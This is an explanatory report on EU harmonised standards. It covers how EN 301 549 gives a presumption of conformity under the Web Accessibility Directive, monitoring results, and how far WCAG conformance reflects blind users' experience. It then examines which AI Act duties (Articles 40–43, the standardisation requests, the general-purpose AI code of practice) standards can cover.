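The difference matters more for who decided that WCAG was good enough. The European Parliament adopted its first position on the directive on 26 February 2014, a month after the standards organisations had adopted EN 301 549. The final vote came in October 2016, so the legislators had more than two years to read the published standard before choosing a specific edition of it. They took no comparable vote on WCAG 2.1. The standards organisations included it in V2.1.2 and the Commission cited that version, while Parliament and the member states kept only the right to object. Neither the directive nor the later citations made the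 standard compulsory.

### From the contrast criterion to Article 4

Success criterion 1.4.3, which requires a contrast ratio of at least 4.5:1 for ordinary text, shows how the legal connection changed. The fallback in Article 6(3) relied on V1.1.2, where the criterion was in clause 9.2.12. It linked that edition's relevant requirements to Article 4 as a group, without a correspondence table.

Since V2.1.2, the criterion has been in clause 9.1.4.3, under the heading "Perceivable", and Annex A has had two correspondence tables, A.1 for websites and A.2 for apps. An app has to satisfy the matching clause in the software chapter, 11.1.4.3.

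Suppose a town's website has grey text with a contrast ratio of 4.54:1. The text satisfies criterion 1.4.3 and therefore clause 9.1.4.3. Annex A links that clause to the requirement in Article 4 that the site be perceivable, and the Official Journal contains the standard's reference. Under Article 6(1), the national authority must therefore presume that the site is perceivable as far as contrast is concerned. If the authority thinks 4.5:1 is too low for people with poor sight, it has to challenge the standard on that point.

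If the ratio is 4.48:1 instead, the text fails the criterion and the town has no presumption of conformity on contrast. The town may still comply with the law, because Article 4 does not mention 4.5:1. But it would have to explain why its text is perceivable despite failing the accepted test, and few towns would do that just to keep a slightly paler grey.

The town can ignore most of the standard's chapters on telephones and hardware. ETSI's *EN 301 549 V3 the harmonized European Standard for ICT Accessibility* describes its requirements as "self-scoping", which means that each begins with a condition and applies only if that condition is true. Clause 9.1.4.3, for example, applies where the product is a web page. The town must still check the other applicable clauses in Annex A.

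### The 2021 citation

The three organisations kept revising the standard under the 2017 request. In November 2019 they published V3.1.1, with the words "Harmonised European Standard" on its title page. The Commission never cited V3.1.1, so despite its title page, meeting it never gave a presumption of conformity under the directive.

The Commission did cite the next version, V3.2.1 of March 2021, in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1339* (2021), which appeared in the Official Journal on 12 August 2021 and took effect that day. The decision withdrew the reference to V2.1.2 from 12 February 2022, so for six months a public body could rely on either version.

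V3.2.1 kept WCAG 2.1. Among other changes, the organisations updated the two tables in Annex A and added two annexes, one with guidance on using the standard and one describing what had changed. The standard moved to WCAG 2.2 only with V4.1.1 in 2026, a revision also meant to support the European Accessibility Act.

### How public bodies declare compliance

The Web Accessibility Directive does not require an outside assessor to approve a public body's website before it goes online. Some other EU laws require products to be checked by a notified body, an organisation that a member state designates to assess them. Under the directive, each public body publishes an accessibility statement on its website, using the Commission's model. For an app, the statement can appear on the body's website or with the other information that users see when they download the app.

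Unlike a manufacturer's declaration of conformity, the statement must list failures. The body must explain which parts of its content are not accessible and why, and describe any accessible alternatives. The statement must also link to a way for anyone to report a problem or ask for information in an accessible form, and to an enforcement procedure for users who get an unsatisfactory answer. The legislators wanted to spare users from going to court each time. Each member state chooses its own procedure, which under the directive could involve an ombudsman.

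A body may fall short of the requirements if meeting them would impose a disproportionate burden. Under Article 5, it has to consider its size and resources, and weigh its costs against the benefits for people with disabilities, taking into account how often and for how long people use the site. A village council might decide that it cannot afford to make old, rarely used planning maps fully accessible. It would have to say so in its statement and, where appropriate, offer an alternative, such as a written description.

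The body makes the first assessment of the burden itself, which leaves room for excuses. To limit this, the preamble rules out lack of priority, time or knowledge as legitimate reasons, and adds that there should be no excuse for buying a content management system that cannot produce accessible pages. The enforcement procedure must also allow for a review of the body's assessment.

The exception limits the duty in Article 4 and does not affect the presumption. If inaccessible maps would cost too much to fix, the council is excused from making them fully accessible for as long as that reason holds, but the maps still do not meet the standard.

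### How member states check

Member states must periodically monitor websites and apps using a method that the Commission lays down. Under Article 8, the method must set out how often to monitor, how to choose the sites, and which pages to test on each site. It must also take account of app updates after the first release and allow for automatic, manual and usability tests. Public bodies must receive the results in a form that helps them correct the faults.

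The legislators wanted the method to be transparent, reproducible and easy to use, so that results from different countries would be comparable. They accepted that tests involving users would be less reproducible than other tests. Member states had to send the Commission their first monitoring reports by 23 December 2021 and must send new ones every three years. The reports are public but do not have to name the websites examined.

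Article 8 also gives the standard a role in monitoring. When the method explains how to demonstrate compliance, it must refer directly to the relevant descriptions in the harmonised standard "when appropriate". Inspectors therefore tend to look for failures using the same clauses that a public body uses to claim the presumption. Although the standard is voluntary, a body that chooses another solution will probably still have its site checked with tests written for EN 301 549.

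The arrangement depends heavily on the state checking itself. Each public body writes its own accessibility statement, and the member state designates the organisations that monitor that body and enforce the rules. The presumption still stops each monitoring organisation from inventing its own meaning for "perceivable". A member state that wants more than the directive's minimum has to put the stricter requirement into its own law.

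### Versions and legal status up to 2021

The legal status in the table is the status under the Web Accessibility Directive.

| Version | WCAG edition | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| V1.1.1 (February 2014) | 2.0 | No presumption; available for use in public procurement |
| V1.1.2 (April 2015) | 2.0 | Named in the directive of 26 October 2016 as the fallback for websites, and for apps if there were no technical specifications; lapsed on 21 December 2018 |
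| V2.1.2 (August 2018) | 2.1 | Cited on 21 December 2018; reference withdrawn from 12 February 2022 |
| V3.1.1 (November 2019) | 2.1 | Never cited; no presumption |
| V3.2.1 (March 2021) | 2.1 | Cited on 12 August 2021 |

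## Does a website that meets the standard turn out to be accessible?

Inspectors have found almost no public websites in the EU that fully meet EN 301 549. There is therefore little evidence of how full conformity affects users, and a detailed study of the question dates from 2012, before the Web Accessibility Directive. Experienced testers also disagree more often than W3C had hoped about whether a page passes.

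### Monitoring results

Member states first monitored their public websites and apps under the directive in 2020 and 2021. The European Commission's *Review of the application of Directive (EU) 2016/2102* (2022) drew on reports from 25 countries, whose inspectors had tested 10,412 websites and 298 apps. Only "a handful" complied fully, and none was completely non-compliant.

A site counts as partially compliant if one item on one page fails, so the label covers both nearly perfect sites and sites that some people cannot use. A picture without a text alternative may leave a page usable, but a keyboard trap, where someone who navigates by keyboard gets stuck in one part of the page, can stop that person from submitting a form. The Commission noted that accessibility experts had no agreed way to weight failures by their effect on users.

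Countries also tested against different requirements. Sixteen checked only the WCAG criteria, and four checked every relevant requirement in the standard. Some monitoring agencies told the Commission they had not known about the other requirements, and some said the outside experts they hired lacked the skills to test them. The WCAG-only tests may have missed few failures on ordinary websites. When Austrian inspectors later tested against the full standard, its requirements for two-way voice communication did not apply to any of the sites they examined in depth. Still, passing a WCAG-only test does not establish that a site qualifies for the full presumption.

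The second round ran from 2022 to 2024. In Austria, inspectors examined 23 websites in depth each year against 49 WCAG criteria, and no site met them all, according to *In-depth checks websites* by the Austrian Research Promotion Agency (FFG). The average site failed 24 criteria in 2022, 21 in 2023 and 20 in 2024. The share of sites that met fewer than half the criteria fell from 39% to 9%, which FFG calls a positive development in its *Overview of the results of the monitoring of digital accessibility*.

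Part of the Austrian improvement came from a change in the rules. In October 2023, W3C declared obsolete criterion 4.1.1, which covers errors in a page's code, and inspectors then counted it as met. Almost half of the 2023 sites had failed it, so this change alone would lower the next year's average number of failed criteria per site by about half a criterion. The samples are also small. The number of apps that met fewer than half of the criteria rose from one of 17 in 2022 to two of 15 in 2024.

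In Germany, too, none of the public websites or apps that inspectors checked in those years met all the requirements, according to the *Landesbericht Niedersachsen* (2026) from Lower Saxony's monitoring office, the Überwachungsstelle Barrierefreie IT. The office itself checked 594 websites and 21 apps, and when it rechecked some of them within a year, it found only slight improvements. By its figures, sites passed about 54% of the requirements if those that did not apply to them count as passed, and about 27% if they do not.

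In Portugal, experts examined 54 websites by hand, according to the *Report on the 2022/24 Monitoring Period* (2024) by the Agência para a Modernização Administrativa (AMA), the national monitoring agency. The average failure rate across the requirements was 43%, the same as in the first round. For apps it was 25% in both rounds.

### What software can check

Ireland reported much faster progress. The share of web pages without errors rose from 22.8% in October 2023 to 58.9% a year later, according to the National Disability Authority's *Summary of Ireland's Monitoring 2022-2024* (2024). The average accessibility score, which accounts for how badly the errors affect users, rose from 31.3% to 46.1%. It reached 55.25% in 2025, according to the Authority's *Ireland's Annual Monitoring Report 2025*.

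These figures come from automated checks, however, which the National Disability Authority says cannot confirm compliance. The software runs every week and public bodies receive a list of errors with advice on fixing them, so they have a reason to work on the faults it detects. The average number of errors per site also fell by only a fifth, from 5,209 to 4,200, and critical errors increased on 10% of the sites between April and September 2024.

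Automated tools cover a small part of the standard. AMA ran the Portuguese tool AccessMonitor on 657 websites and tested 13 requirements, while experts examining sites by hand tested 56. Austria's automated checks also covered 13 WCAG criteria. Software companies quote higher figures, and the Commission repeated one of 57% in its review. But that figure is a share of individual problems rather than requirements, and a fault that software finds easily, such as poor contrast, can occur hundreds of times on a site.

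Software can miss failures even for the requirements it covers. Three of the 13 requirements that AccessMonitor checks fall under the principle "perceivable". The tool found an average failure rate of 86% for these three, while the experts found that every site in their smaller sample failed all of them.

Results for criterion 4.1.2 differ far more. It requires the code of a button or form field to identify the control's name and function, so that a screen reader can announce them. In a 2022 automated test of government websites across Europe, discussed in the European Commission's review, 99.5% passed. In Austria's in-depth checks, no more than 4% of sites passed in any year. The two samples contained different sites, but such a wide gap suggests that the software tested only a small part of the criterion.

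### Whether experts agree

People have to judge what software cannot, and they often disagree. While drafting WCAG 2.0, W3C's working group considered defining "reliably human testable" to mean that at least 80% of knowledgeable evaluators would be expected to agree on a result. When someone asked whether 80% was arbitrary, Boland, of the US standards institute NIST, replied that the research literature seemed to support it.

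In *Testability and validity of WCAG 2.0*, Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper (2010) asked 22 experts and 27 non-experts to evaluate four fairly complex web pages. Agreement was below 80% on about half of the criteria. The experts missed 32% of the true problems, and 20% of the problems they reported were false. The non-experts missed 49%, and 42% of the problems they reported were false.

Suppose a page has ten real problems. At these rates, an expert finds about seven and reports one or two that do not exist. A non-expert finds about five and reports nearly four false ones. If the town that owns the site works through the non-expert's list, it will spend much of its effort on parts of the page that were fine and leave about half of the real problems unfixed.

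*Is accessibility conformance an elusive property?* (2012), a further study by the same researchers, found that agreement among 25 experienced evaluators averaged 70–75% and almost never reached 80%. Trained novices agreed with one another just as often but were less accurate, so agreement alone does not show that a verdict is right. The best method, pooling the findings of two experienced evaluators who had worked separately, caught at most 76% of the true problems, and 24% of the findings were false positives.

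The evaluators did not consult one another, which may have lowered agreement. In a post, Brajnik and colleagues denied that the results were a "deal breaker" for WCAG and suggested that discussion might help, although nobody had tested this. Four pages are also a narrow basis for conclusions about the whole web.

Later work on the directive found a similar problem. The EU-funded project WAI-CooP started from studies showing "significant discrepancies" in how countries and public bodies applied the common standard, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*. The project developed more than 90 test rules to make interpretations more consistent. The Commission's review gives an example of a difference such rules have to resolve. One test method may fail a text alternative for being too long, although WCAG sets no maximum length, while another only issues a warning. W3C also acknowledged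 in *Challenges with Accessibility Guidelines Conformance and Testing, and Approaches for Mitigating Them* (2020) that WCAG's page-by-page method of verifying conformance is hard to apply to some sites.

This makes the presumption less certain for a public body than it appears. A town's consultant may pass a site that an inspector later fails, even if neither made an obvious mistake.

### The problems that blind users met

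Even if everyone agreed that a site met every criterion, blind people might still have trouble using it. In *Guidelines are Only Half of the Story*, Power, Freire and colleagues (2012) investigated how far meeting the criteria helps them. They recruited 32 blind screen-reader users and had ten of them try each of 16 websites, on tasks such as finding council tax information or booking concert tickets. The participants said aloud what they were thinking and rated how serious each problem was.

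The participants met 1,383 problems, counting each occurrence. The researchers found no WCAG 2.0 criterion that clearly addressed 49.6% of them. About 42% occurred on pages that violated a relevant criterion, and the remaining 8.4% on pages that satisfied the relevant criterion. So even if correcting every violation had removed the corresponding problem, 58% of the problems would have remained.

WCAG 2.0 covered some types of problem much better than others:

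| Type of problem | Occurrences | Share covered by WCAG 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Content in an unexpected place | 99 | 0% |
| Expected content missing from a page | 88 | 0% |
| Irrelevant content before the part the user needs | 86 | 45.3% |
| Too little feedback after an action | 72 | 68.1% |
| Content that users could not make sense of | 65 | 67.6% |
| Functions that did not work as expected | 50 | 26.0% |
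| Pages too slow to load | 27 | 0% |

On a museum's website, for example, users followed a link to an object in the collection but could not find out which room it was in. Power and colleagues thought accessibility guidelines should address such problems, even though they would annoy sighted visitors too and could be seen as usability problems. Earlier research had found that blind people rated the problems they shared with other users as more severe, and WCAG already deals with some usability matters, such as helping users to correct errors.

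The legal answer depends on whether "understandable" and "operable" in Article 4 include a sensible arrangement of content. If they do, the standard covers only part of the duty. Otherwise, a site can be hard for blind people to use and still comply.

The problems on pages that satisfied a criterion had different causes. Participants often could not tell where a link led, and in 35% of these cases the page had met the criterion on link purpose. Sixteen problems concerned videos that had a written description, which level A permits, but users wanted an audio description. The European standard would have required an audio description because it includes the relevant level AA criterion.

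Power and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the number of problems between sites that conformed to WCAG 2.0 and sites that did not. This is weak evidence that conformity makes no difference. They could find only one site at level AA and one at AAA, and they counted three sites as conforming although each had a single level A failure. The seven sites in the conforming group averaged about 59 problems, against 108 for the other nine. But the non-conforming group included large commercial sites, such as Ticketmaster and Ford, which may have been harder to use for other reasons.

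The number of criteria a site violated was more informative. Sites that violated more criteria caused more problems per user, with a correlation of 0.54 after the researchers excluded Ticketmaster as an outlier. That correlation accounts for about 29% of the variation between sites. It suggests that a site can become easier to use as it meets more criteria, even if it never meets them all.

The study included only blind people and predates WCAG 2.1, so its percentages do not carry over directly to the present standard. But Britain's Disability Rights Commission also found a large gap in 2004, when it had people with various disabilities try 100 websites. WCAG 1.0 did not cover 45% of the problems they reported.

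Users surveyed for the European Commission reported modest progress. In an easy-to-read questionnaire with 656 respondents, 57% found government websites easier to use than three years before, most of them only "a little bit". In the standard consultation, 57% did not think disabled people could use online information as well as others. People chose whether to take part, so these figures may not represent all disabled users.

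### Replies to the criticism

The standard's defenders can reply that it sets a minimum. The directive's preamble and W3C's warnings about WCAG support this, and the Irish authority calls EN 301 549 the minimum standard. German inspectors went beyond it by testing for sign language and easy-to-read text.

This is a fair reply to anyone who expected the criteria to solve every problem. But the presumption of conformity gives a public body little reason to improve its site once it meets the minimum, and most sites have not yet met it.

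The standard's functional performance statements fill some of the gaps. They describe needs that designers can miss when working from a list of criteria, and AMA used them to help work out which users the failures affect. For most of the needs, over 80% of the Portuguese websites had at least one relevant failure. The figure for limited cognition, language or learning was only 64%, but that may be only because the standard contains fewer requirements for these users. An annex to V3.2.1 states that these users need further guidelines and standards. The functional performance statements do not make up for this in law, because they are not a separate test.

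Another defence, which is largely true, is that nobody could have monitored thousands of websites without a shared text. According to the Commission, the directive led to national web accessibility laws in 22 member states that had none, and countries have been able to use one another's testing tools. But WCAG had already given researchers enough of a shared text to measure government websites in 2007, when they found that only about 5% passed automated and manual checks. The directive added a legal duty to check and led to far more tests.

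Disability organisations have mostly criticised how authorities apply the rules. BAG SELBSTHILFE (2024), a German umbrella body, had the impression that authorities see accessibility mainly as a compulsory task. It wrote that officials often have little idea what accessibility means, and that many who do see a need to act settle for an alternative version for people with impaired sight. In a longer version of the statement, it accepted that authorities generally know and apply the rules, but found that they often don't understand disabled people's needs.

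An official can complete any checklist without thinking about the people it is for. BAG SELBSTHILFE described this risk in its complaint but did not object to the presumption itself. In its response to the Commission's review, the European Disability Forum called for more expertise and a better way for users to give feedback, neither of which would require changing the criteria.

### What testable criteria achieved

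A precise criterion makes failures easy to prove, but it does not ensure that anyone corrects them. The contrast criterion relies on a simple calculation, yet 83% of the sites that Austrian inspectors examined in depth in 2024 failed it, compared with 87% in 2022. Unclear wording cannot explain this. The Commission found a shortage of skills, with many public bodies unsure what to ask of suppliers and unable to check what they had bought.

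Very few public bodies can have qualified for the presumption of conformity on every point, so it has mostly protected the parts of a site that meet individual clauses. The clauses have also given developers and inspectors a common list of faults to check for, and the Irish figures suggest that public bodies correct faults when someone keeps reporting them.

The list is less useful to someone whose problem is not on it. A blind resident, for example, might be unable to find the page on parking permits because the town has put it under "Environment". The site may violate no criterion, and an authority that wanted to object would have to show that Article 4 requires more than the standard does. Monitoring will seldom find such a case, because inspectors mostly check websites against the standard and rarely check whether the standard reflects what users experience. The resident can complain,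 but few people do. Austria's complaint bodies handled 80 complaints in three years, and BAG SELBSTHILFE reports that many disabled people find it too much trouble to go to an arbitration body or ombudsman. Testable criteria make the presumption practical to apply, but its fairness to users depends on research like that of Power and colleagues, and on how quickly the standards organisations act on it.

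## Which AI Act duties can a standard cover?

The essential requirements of the Web Accessibility Directive fit in one sentence. The AI Act has seven articles of requirements for high-risk systems, plus separate duties for general-purpose AI models. Under Article 40, a cited standard can give a presumption of conformity with either set, but the Commission appears to have requested standards only for high-risk systems so far. Developers of general-purpose models can follow a code of practice instead, though it has less legal force than a cited standard.

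### Article 40, clause by clause

*Article 40*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, reproduces the current text. Under Article 40(1), authorities must presume that a high-risk system meets the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III if it conforms to a harmonised standard, or parts of one, whose reference is in the Official Journal. They must also presume that a general-purpose AI model that conforms to such a standard meets the obligations in Sections 2 and 3 of Chapter V. Both presumptions apply only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations".

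Article 40(2) obliges the Commission to request, "without undue delay", standards on all the requirements in Section 2. For general-purpose models it must do so only "as applicable", which seems to leave it some discretion. The Commission must also request reporting and documentation methods that would help AI systems use less energy and fewer other resources, but none of the ten items in its current request is about energy.

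The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended this paragraph to also require the Commission to request standards, or similar documents, that help firms comply with the AI Act and EU product laws at the same time. A maker of medical devices with built-in AI might otherwise have to work through two overlapping sets of standards.

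Article 40(3) requires the people who draft the standards to seek to promote investment, innovation and legal certainty, take account of international standards that are consistent with EU values, and ensure a balanced representation of interests. A standard does not lose its presumption of conformity if its drafters fall short of these aims.

Article 40(1) does not cover several duties. A standard cannot give a presumption that a system is not one of the prohibited kinds, such as social scoring, or a presumption of compliance with the duty to label deepfakes. For deepfake labelling, the Commission relies on a separate code of practice, which more than 180 organisations had signed by the start of August, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

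Article 40(1) does not mention Section 3 of Chapter III either, although that section contains the quality management duty in Article 17. The Commission still requested a quality management standard and has now cited one, EN 18286. In July 2026 the legislators amended Article 40(2) to refer to a presumption of conformity with Sections 2 and 3, but left Article 40(1) unchanged.

### The requirements for high-risk systems

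The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan, assisting in robotic surgery and sorting job applications as examples of high-risk uses. The provider, the firm that develops the system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, is normally responsible for meeting the requirements. The table shows what Articles 9 to 15 could mean for a hypothetical program that ranks job applicants.

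| Article | What the provider must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Find and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life | Check whether the ranking puts older applicants at a disadvantage |
| 10, data | Use training and test data that meet quality criteria, and look for bias | Compare past applicants in the data with the people who now apply |
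| 11, technical documentation | Keep a file that shows how the system complies | Describe the design, the data and the test results |
| 12, record-keeping | Build in logs that record events automatically | Record which version ranked which application, and when |
| 13, transparency | Explain the system's abilities and limits to the organisation that uses it | Warn employers that the ranking is less reliable for unusual careers |
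| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can monitor and override it | Let a recruiter change the order and see what influenced it |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each and maintain it | Stop applicants from raising their rank with hidden text in a CV |

Like Article 4 of the accessibility directive, these articles describe results and contain few figures. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider of the ranking program has to work out what is appropriate for ranking applicants. Under Article 8, it must take into account what the system is for and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The provider therefore has many judgements to defend, and a presumption of conformity could spare it much of that work.

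### The two requests

The Commission sent its first request for AI standards, M/593 or C(2023)3215, to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023. The AI Act was still a proposal, so the drafters had to write standards for articles whose wording could still change. The accessibility request, M/376, also came before the law that later relied on its results, but its drafters were writing for procurement and had no draft articles to match.

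*Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) repealed M/593 and replaced it with M/613. The Commission wanted the request to reflect the final text of the Act, and CEN and CENELEC had reported "significant delays" in September 2024. M/613 kept the scope and the list of ten deliverables.

Eight of the ten items the Commission requested correspond to requirements in Section 2. Risk management, data, logging, transparency and human oversight have one item each. Article 15 has three, because the Commission asked separately for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Technical documentation has no item of its own, and the drafters have to cover it in the other standards, particularly the one on quality management. Quality management is the ninth item. The tenth is conformity assessment, in which a provider or an outside body checks a system. The Commission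 will accept a document that is not a harmonised standard for this last item.

M/613 set a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks after its date. CEN and CENELEC had two months to submit an updated work programme and had to report on progress every three months. If the three months ran from the date of the decision, the first progress report was due after the final one, so the deadline was hardly realistic. In the reports, the two organisations must explain how they have involved small firms and civil society, respected the law on fundamental rights and data protection, and taken account of ETSI's work. (The Commission addressed the request only to CEN and CENELEC, whereas all three organisations had received the accessibility mandates.)

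The request expires on 28 February 2027. The Commission extended the expiry date when it replaced M/593, and it may have to extend it again if any standards are unfinished by then.

In an annex, the European Commission set rules for drafting the standards. Each standard must have a correspondence table that also lists the relevant requirements it does not cover. If a standard and the Act define a term differently, the Act's definition prevails. The drafters must follow the state of the art, which the Commission defines as accepted good practice. This need not include research still at an experimental stage. They must also treat "accuracy" as a system's ability to do the task it was designed for, with statistical accuracy as only one way to measure it.

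Under another of these rules, a clause that only refers to another standard may not claim to cover the legal requirements that standard addresses. This would have been a problem for EN 301 549, whose web chapter consists largely of such clauses. Read literally, the rule prevents JTC 21 from claiming coverage of Article 10 with a clause that only refers to an ISO standard on data quality. The committee would have to write the specification into its own text or adopt the ISO standard as a European one. Either way, it must ensure that the content is compatible with the Act.

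### What the Joint Research Centre wanted from the standards

The Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), described six qualities that the standards should have. In the JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a policy brief from 2024, seven authors derived them from the Act and from M/593:

- The standards should address risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. International AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses the AI.
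- They should deal with the AI system itself, from the first idea to its use after sale, as well as with how the firm is run.
- They should contain clear requirements that someone can verify. Guidance and recommendations alone cannot support a presumption of conformity.
- As far as possible, the requirements should work in every sector. Specific ones can be added for certain sectors or types of system, such as computer vision.
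- They should cover current techniques, including generative AI, which many existing international standards do not address.
- They should fit together, because a decision about data, for instance, can affect robustness and cybersecurity.

Requirements that suit every sector are hard to write precisely. One that applies equally to exam scoring and surgical robots will probably be general, and two providers may then read it differently. The JRC paper accepts that a standard may not be able to fix the accuracy threshold, the oversight measure or the full contents of the log for every system. It expects the standard to specify how a provider chooses these things, tests them and documents the choice. A provider that follows such a standard may therefore get a presumption of conformity for having chosen and measured its own accuracy threshold properly. For web accessibility, by contrast, EN 301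 549 itself sets the contrast ratio at 4.5:1.

The paper predicted that a small number of documents would contain most of the general requirements. At the time, JTC 21 listed 37 standardisation activities, including international standards it was adopting and European ones it was writing from scratch. Agreeing on the scope of new projects had often been difficult and had caused delays.

### What changes for a provider

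For some systems, Article 43 makes the need for an outside check depend on whether the provider followed the standards. The effect is greatest for biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces or infers their emotions. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*, a provider that has applied the cited standards can either assess its own system, which is called internal control, or have an outside notified body assess it. A provider must use a notified body if it has applied the standards only in part or not at all, or if there are no harmonised standards and no common specifications.

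Imagine a company that sells software for recognising faces in video from security cameras. If it applies all the relevant cited standards, it can assess the software itself. If it skips part of a standard because its own method works better, it loses that option, even if its method really is better. The consequences are milder if the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction. The notified body then needs to assess only the part that the restriction affects. (Where police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the system, the market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body.)

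The other uses in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, include education, employment and access to essential services. Providers of systems for these uses use internal control whether or not they apply a standard. The provider of the program that ranks job applicants therefore never needs a notified body under Annex III, much like a town that assesses its own website under the accessibility directive. Applying the standard would still help if a market surveillance authority later doubted the system, because the provider would not have to show that its test for bias was good enough.

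For AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, the provider follows that law's assessment procedure. Some of these laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. Under the version of Article 43(3) that the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, the manufacturer of a product with high-risk AI may do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the requirements in Section 2. A toy maker that meets every toy standard could therefore still need an outside assessor because one AI standard is missing.

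EN 18286 cannot satisfy these conditions by itself, because a quality management standard does not cover all of Section 2. No provider has needed the presumption yet, since the duties for Annex III systems apply only from 2 December 2027 and those for AI in products from 2 August 2028. But a company now designing face recognition software cannot be sure whether it will need a notified body.

A provider can sometimes establish conformity without an AI standard. If a high-risk system falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, and satisfies that law's conditions, it counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The July 2026 regulation removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's requirements apply directly. The Commission will write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules. Until standards for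 those requirements exist, machine makers can use the AI Act standards to gain a presumption of conformity under the machinery law.

### If the standards do not arrive

Article 41 allows the Commission to write common specifications itself. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 41*, it must first have requested a standard, and one of four things must then have gone wrong:

- none of the standards organisations accepted the request;
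- they missed the deadline;
- the standards do not deal adequately with fundamental rights;
- the standards do not comply with the request.

There must also be no cited standard covering the requirements, and none expected "within a reasonable period". The Commission then consults an advisory forum of stakeholders, informs the member states' committee on standardisation, and adopts the specifications under a procedure in which member-state representatives vote.

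CEN and CENELEC did not deliver all the standards by 31 August 2025, so the Commission can cite the missed deadline as a ground for adopting common specifications where standards are missing. Article 41 also requires that no reference to a harmonised standard be expected to be published within a "reasonable period", which it does not define. The Commission therefore has a reason to wait as long as the drafters can credibly promise a standard soon.

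Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard, but they put more pressure on providers to follow them, because a provider that does not must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. Article 40 contains no such rule for standards. A member state that finds a common specification inadequate can ask the Commission to amend it. Article 41 gives the Parliament no such right, although the Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard. Once the Commission cites a standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the common specifications.

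The accessibility directive contained a similar fallback for mobile apps, which the Commission never had to use.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The provider of the program that ranks applicants may have built it on another company's general-purpose model. The program is a high-risk system, and the standards under M/613 should apply to it whatever model it contains. The company that supplies the model has its own duties under Chapter V. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires it to document the model for the authorities, give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its limits, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Companies that release a model openly under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

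Systemic risk here means the possibility of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Their developers must also assess and reduce this risk, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack, as activemind.legal's *Article 55* sets out.

No harmonised standard covers any of these duties, and none appears to be on the way. The title of M/613 limits it to high-risk systems, and according to the JRC paper, M/593 had already excluded the duties for general-purpose models. In its questions and answers, the European Commission also describes the standards now in preparation as being for high-risk systems.

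Articles 53(4) and 55(2) allow a developer to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". Independent experts wrote such a code with input from industry and other groups, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes three chapters. Those on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, and the one on safety and security is for the few whose models may pose systemic risks. The transparency chapter includes a form for documenting a model. The Commission and the AI Board, which consists of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

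The Commission lists 21 companies and organisations that have signed the whole code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller European developers such as Aleph Alpha and LINAGORA. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta is not on the list. A developer that has not signed still has all the legal duties and must show the Commission that its own way of meeting them is adequate.

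### How much a signature is worth

In the preamble to the July 2026 regulation, the European Parliament and Council said that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". They also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by an implementing act. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking account of the AI Board's opinion, and publishes the result. Article 53(4) still refers to an "approved" code, which presumably now means one the Commission has found adequate.

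Harmonised standards and, under Article 41, common specifications both give a presumption of conformity. The European Commission calls the presumption "unique to harmonised standards" in its questions and answers, but that is true only in comparison with codes.

| | Harmonised standard | Common specifications | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | A European standardisation organisation | The Commission | Independent experts, in the case of the 2025 code |
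| What gives it legal effect | Citation in the Official Journal | An implementing act | A finding by the Commission that it is adequate |
| Presumption of conformity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Developer of a general-purpose model that does not follow it | Must show adequate alternative means | Must justify an equivalent solution | Must show adequate alternative means |

Suppose a developer fills in the code's documentation form, and the firm behind the ranking program complains that it contains too little information. If the form were part of a cited standard, the authorities would have to presume that the completed form was sufficient. Under the code, the developer can reply that the Commission found the form adequate. That argument is strong, particularly because the Commission also supervises these models. But the Act does not oblige the Commission to presume that the documentation is sufficient,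 and a court would be free to judge it on its merits.

The practical difference may therefore be small as long as the Commission supports the code. The Commission has to keep monitoring whether the code achieves its objectives, and the difference would grow if that monitoring led it to withdraw its support.

The words "until a harmonised standard is published" could also cause difficulty, because they might refer to when a standards organisation publishes the text or to when the Commission later cites it. Under the first reading, developers could lose the right to rely on the code before the standard gave them a presumption. The Commission never cited EN 301 549 V3.1.1, so such a gap could last. The second reading makes more sense, but the legislators did not specify it.

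### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market by then, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these models, has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026, EUbusiness reported.

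The code's legal status did not change on that date, but signing it began to matter more. A company that had neither signed nor prepared another explanation could now face enforcement. Signatories must be able to show that they keep their promises, because following the code is what demonstrates compliance. They also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, meant to ensure that they all apply the code in the same way.

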